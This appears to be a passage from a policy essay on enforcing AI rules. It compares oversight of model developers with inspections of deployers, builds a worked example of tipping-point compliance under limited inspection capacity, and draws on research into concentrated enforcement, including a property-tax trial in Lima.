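Supporters of spending more on overseeing developers argue that one correction reaches everyone who uses the product. Suppose 5,000 firms rank applicants with the same general-purpose model, and each wrongly rejects ten people a year. Of these 50,000 mistakes, 5,000 come from a defect in the model and the rest from how managers use it. At OSHA's cost of about $3,400 per inspection, $100,000 pays for 29 visits, which would prevent at most 290 wrongful rejections a year. The same money might employ a specialist to examine the model. The specialist would be the better choice even with a 6% chance of getting the defect fixed.

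But the other 45,000 mistakes would remain, and a second specialist could do little about them, because many harms arise only when somebody uses a model for a particular decision. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also explains that the duties of the most advanced developers mainly concern other dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A developer could meet all these duties while thousands of its customers sent no notices to applicants.

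Christoph cites a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office has about 40 now and each new post costs €100,000 a year, hiring 120 more would add €12 million to its annual costs. At OSHA's cost per inspection, that money would pay for roughly 4,000 inspections, enough to visit about 1% of the EU firms that use AI. If the visits worked as well as those to Norwegian importers, about 1,100 more firms would comply. For firms that weren't visited, the risk of inspection would rise by only one percentage point.

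On these rough figures, the next €12 million would do more good at the AI Office, provided it pays for people who can test developers' claims. Once the office can test those claims, the case for spending more there weakens. The comparison also applies only to a shared budget, which the EU doesn't have, since each member state funds its own authority. More staff in Brussels can't make up for a national authority that has no inspectors for deployers.

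US states may lose the choice between enforcing against developers and enforcing against deployers. Mills reports that a draft bill in the House of Representatives would block state laws on AI development for three years but leave states their authority over deployment and use. A state enforcer would then have to spend most of its AI budget on deployers, even where having the developer fix the problem would be cheaper.

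## A worked example: 50,000 deployers and 2,000 inspections a year

This invented example shows how fines, inspections, scans and letters affect one another. Suppose an agency oversees 50,000 deployers and can complete 2,000 inspections a year, each of which can lead to a fine. Following the rules costs a deployer $5,000 a year, and the largest fine the agency can collect from a deployer is $50,000.

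If the agency picks firms at random, each has a 4% chance of an inspection, so a violator's expected penalty is $2,000. A firm that weighs only money will violate, because compliance costs $3,000 more than that. Compliance would be cheaper only if the chance of inspection exceeded 10%, which would take more than 5,000 random inspections a year.

Some firms comply whatever the agency does, because the owner feels obliged to or a large client insists. Suppose this describes 20,000 of the firms, and the other 30,000 do whatever is cheaper. With random inspections, all 30,000 violate the rules, and 40% of visits go to firms that were complying anyway.

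### Two outcomes from the same budget

Now the agency adds an automated check of websites. The check can see only part of what firms do, so it flags just 30% of violators, but for now assume it never flags a firm that complies. Inspectors visit only flagged firms. If there are few violators, inspectors can visit every flagged firm, and a violator has a 30% chance of a fine. If there are many, the 2,000 inspections have to be spread among them. With V violators, each one's chance of a fine is therefore

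min(30%, 2,000/V)

| Violators | Flagged firms | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 9,000 | 6.7% | $3,333 | Violate |
| 20,000 | 6,000 | 10% | $5,000 | No difference |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 20% | $10,000 | Comply |
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | $15,000 | Comply |

With the same law, fine and number of inspectors, violating is cheaper than complying only when more than 20,000 firms violate. So if 30,000 firms violate this year, they will do it again next year, but if only 1,000 violate, perhaps by mistake, the rest will go on complying.

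The agency also fines far more firms when it is failing. With 30,000 violators it imposes 2,000 fines a year, and with 1,000 it imposes 300 and has 1,700 inspections to spare. To get from 30,000 violators to 1,000, it would need slightly more than 3,000 inspections a year until the number of violators fell below 20,000. Until then, the extra thousand inspections would cost about $3.4 million a year, at OSHA's cost of $3,400 each.

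Economists have found this pattern in several models. Bond and Hagerty (2009) show in *Preventing crime waves* that it arises when an enforcer has to fix its resources in advance. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, apply the idea to a pollution regulator with a fixed budget for prosecutions. In their example with 1,000 firms, a budget of just over $10,000 is enough to sustain full compliance, but restoring compliance after every firm has started violating takes more than $10 million. The regulator can also lose control through bad luck. If it can cope with ten violators and each firm has a 0.8% chance of violating by mistake, there is an 18% chance in any year that more than ten will do so.

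The trap is less certain when firms' compliance costs differ. Suppose the costs of the 30,000 firms are spread evenly between $1,000 and $9,000, so that the average is still $5,000. The 8,750 firms with the lowest costs will then comply to avoid an expected penalty of $3,333. That leaves 21,250 violators and raises the expected penalty to about $4,700, so more firms comply, and this continues until they all do. If costs range only from $4,000 to $6,000, no firm complies at $3,333 and the trap remains. An agency would therefore want to know how many firms can comply cheaply before concluding that it is stuck.

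### One sector at a time

Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, and Beau Kilmer argued that an enforcer can escape the trap without extra staff. Kleiman's blog post *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) explains the argument with two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of punishment and expects to lose $7.50, so both prefer to violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies. Bob is then the only possible violator and would certainly be punished, so he complies too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

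Kleiman and Kilmer call this "dynamic concentration". The enforcer focuses on one group until that group complies, then uses the freed capacity to add another.

The agency could announce that it will spend all 2,000 inspections on one sector of 10,000 deployers. Even if every firm in the sector violates the rules, each has a 20% chance of a fine and an expected penalty of $10,000. Complying is cheaper whatever the other firms do, so no firm has to guess how its competitors will behave.

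Suppose the sector then complies except for the 2% of firms, 200 in all, that make mistakes. The check flags 60 of them, which leaves 1,940 inspections for the next sector. By the fifth and last sector, the agency still has 1,760 inspections, enough for an expected penalty of at least $8,800. If each sector takes a year, the agency reaches near-full compliance in five years without adding staff.

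The check frees up capacity only because it lets inspectors ignore firms that comply. With random inspections, keeping each firm's chance of inspection at 10% in a sector of 10,000 takes 1,000 visits every year, however many firms comply. At that rate, the agency's 2,000 inspections could never cover more than about 20,000 deployers. Even that is better than spreading the inspections evenly and deterring nobody. *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort* (Lando and Shavell, 2002) shows this with tax audits. If a false deduction saves $100 and the penalty is $1,000, giving everyone a 6% chance of being audited deters no one, while giving half the population a 12% chance deters that half.

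They also find that the advantage disappears if the government can add inspectors at a constant cost per inspector, because if deterring one sector is then worth paying for, so is deterring all of them at once. The case for concentration is therefore strongest for an agency with a fixed budget.

If inspections are concentrated in some sectors first, firms in the sectors that have to wait may drop even cheap duties such as notices. It may also seem unfair to inspect dentists and leave accountants alone. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, reply to a similar objection that an enforcer with an order of priority still gives everyone who complies the same treatment, and treats only violators differently. That defence is reasonable if inspectors do eventually reach the later sectors.

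### What happened in Lima

The best field evidence comes from property taxes. In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) worked with Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, to study 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a payment in early 2021. The district's strongest measure was garnishment (taking the money from a person's bank account), and the district could carry out about 400 garnishments a month.

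The researchers randomly assigned half of the taxpayers to the district's usual approach. The district told them all at once that they were late, sent most of them a legal writ and garnished some of those who still hadn't paid. It ranked the other half by how much it could expect to collect from them. The top 400 got a deadline, six weeks away on average, after which the district would garnish their accounts. The next 400 got a longer deadline. As people paid, others moved up the list.

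Over five months the district collected 9.2% more from the group with priorities, or 7.5% more after adjusting for a few large payments. It made almost the same number of garnishments in both groups (533 and 531) and sent about a third as many notices and writs to the group with priorities, so the gain came from how the district used its capacity. It later adopted a simpler version with two rounds of threats.

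This supports concentration, but it isn't evidence of tipping. The district already collected most of what it was owed, and the change raised that amount by less than a tenth. It also knew exactly who had not paid, whereas an agency enforcing AI rules has to find violators first. Most properties in the district were homes, so the trial is weak evidence of how businesses respond.

The trial also complicates the theory, because writs that the district seldom enforced raised payment about as much as a place in the top group did. This suggests that many taxpayers were not calculating the odds of enforcement. People also took time to pay, so threatening very small groups would have left enforcement capacity unused. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that can collect by force from 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it gets 100 payments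 in 50 days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it gets 150. An AI agency might likewise target a sector somewhat larger than it could handle if no one complied.

In an earlier laboratory experiment by Chassang and colleagues, a known order of priority also produced more compliance than random audits, though less than theory predicts. Random audits did not always lead to low compliance. Telling players individually how close they were to an audit helped more than telling them how many others had complied. This suggests that sending deployers a letter such as "your sector is next, and inspections start in March" would work better than publishing a national compliance statistic.

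The other evidence is from policing. In the mid-1990s, Boston's Operation Ceasefire told gang members that the police would concentrate on the next few gang killings. Chassang and colleagues cite an evaluation that Chassang co-wrote, covering dozens of cities, which found a significant effect on homicides. But the programme also involved respected community members, so the order of priority can't explain the whole effect.

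### Moving out of the way

Concentrating inspections works only on firms that know about it. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005) argues that enforcers should communicate threats directly, because offenders may not notice even a large change in their risk. Concentration also fails if firms can move to a group the agency is ignoring. *Focusing Law Enforcement When Offenders Can Choose Location* (Friehe and Miceli, 2014) finds that when moving is easy, concentration makes sense only where violations do more harm.

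Choosing whom to inspect by sector is fairly safe, because a dental practice can't become an accountancy firm to avoid an inspection. Choosing by hiring tool is worse, because if the agency announced that it would inspect one product's customers, a firm could cancel its subscription and buy another product for much less than $5,000. A firm in the chosen sector might still hand its screening to a recruiter outside the sector, so the agency should put recruiters in the first group.

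Lemos and Stein (2010) suggest concentrating enforcement on the worst violations instead. Violators then try not to be among the worst, which puts the next-worst at risk of enforcement, so they reduce their violations too. A firm can't avoid this by changing sector, but the agency would have to know which firms are worst, and with hiring tools it rarely does.

### Changing one assumption at a time

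**If fines are capped at $10,000**, spending $5,000 to comply makes financial sense only if the chance of a fine exceeds 50%. The automated check flags just 30% of violators, so the expected penalty can't exceed $3,000, even when there are hardly any violators and inspectors visit every flagged firm. Near-full compliance therefore no longer sustains itself, even if the agency concentrates on one sector of 10,000 firms. The agency could still enforce duties that cost less than $3,000. To enforce the full $5,000 duty, it would need a fine above about $16,700 or a check that flags more than half of violators.

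Suppose the check also flags 20% of the firms that comply. With only 1,000 violators, it flags 300 of them and 9,800 compliant firms. Inspectors can visit about a fifth of the flagged firms, so a violator's chance of a fine falls from 30% to 5.9%, which is too low to maintain near-full compliance. The false-alarm rate could be at most about 12% for near-full compliance to last.

Concentration still works at first, but after two sectors the agency has too few inspections left to deter a third. Holding a compliant sector at a 10% chance now takes about 670 inspections a year instead of a handful, because most visits go to innocent firms. Sending an inexpensive letter before visiting could solve much of this. If replies cleared three-quarters of the innocent firms, the false-alarm rate would drop to 5% and near-full compliance would hold again, as long as violators couldn't get off the list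 by lying.

If every firm can correct its first violation without a penalty, even a 20% chance of an inspection costs a violator nothing. Near-full compliance is then no longer expected, and the sector plan no longer works. Compliance spreads only as fast as inspectors can deliver warnings, and at 2,000 visits a year, reaching 30,000 violators would take at least 15 years.

Nyborg and Telle reach the opposite conclusion about warnings. In their model, firms that violated by mistake correct themselves after a warning, which saves the budget for prosecuting the others and practically eliminates the risk of losing control. But their regulator audits every firm every year, and they note that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem. In this example, detection is the main problem, and each warning uses up an inspection.

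The agency could save those inspections by mailing the warning as soon as the check flags a firm, if the law allows it. It would send 9,000 warnings in the first year and keep its inspectors for firms that ignored them. Those firms would face a 22% chance of a fine even if nobody obeyed, so obeying would be cheaper. If the check flagged 30% of the remaining violators each year, about 5,000 would be left after five years.

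The example has so far assumed that all 30,000 violators know the law and choose to break it. Suppose instead that 12,000 of them would comply if somebody explained it clearly. Random inspections then become useful, because a visit to one of these firms can bring it into compliance regardless of the expected penalty.

Advice could also end the high-violation state without extra inspections. If a letter with clear instructions persuaded all 12,000, the number of violators would fall to 18,000, below the tipping point. The expected penalty for the rest would rise to about $5,600, and complying would become cheaper than violating for them too. Letters to all 50,000 deployers would cost $100,000, at $2 each. But this works only if the letter persuades more than 10,000 firms. If it persuaded only 3% of the violators, 29,100 would remain, and they would have no new reason to comply.

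An agency that isn't sure its advice will reach that many firms could concentrate both its advice and its inspections. Braithwaite (2018) proposes combining concentrated deterrence with support and responsive regulation. Here, that could mean sending templates to firms in a sector and offering their trade association a training session some months before inspectors arrive. Firms that only needed an explanation would already be complying by then, and the agency could use its 2,000 inspections on those that had understood the rule and ignored it.
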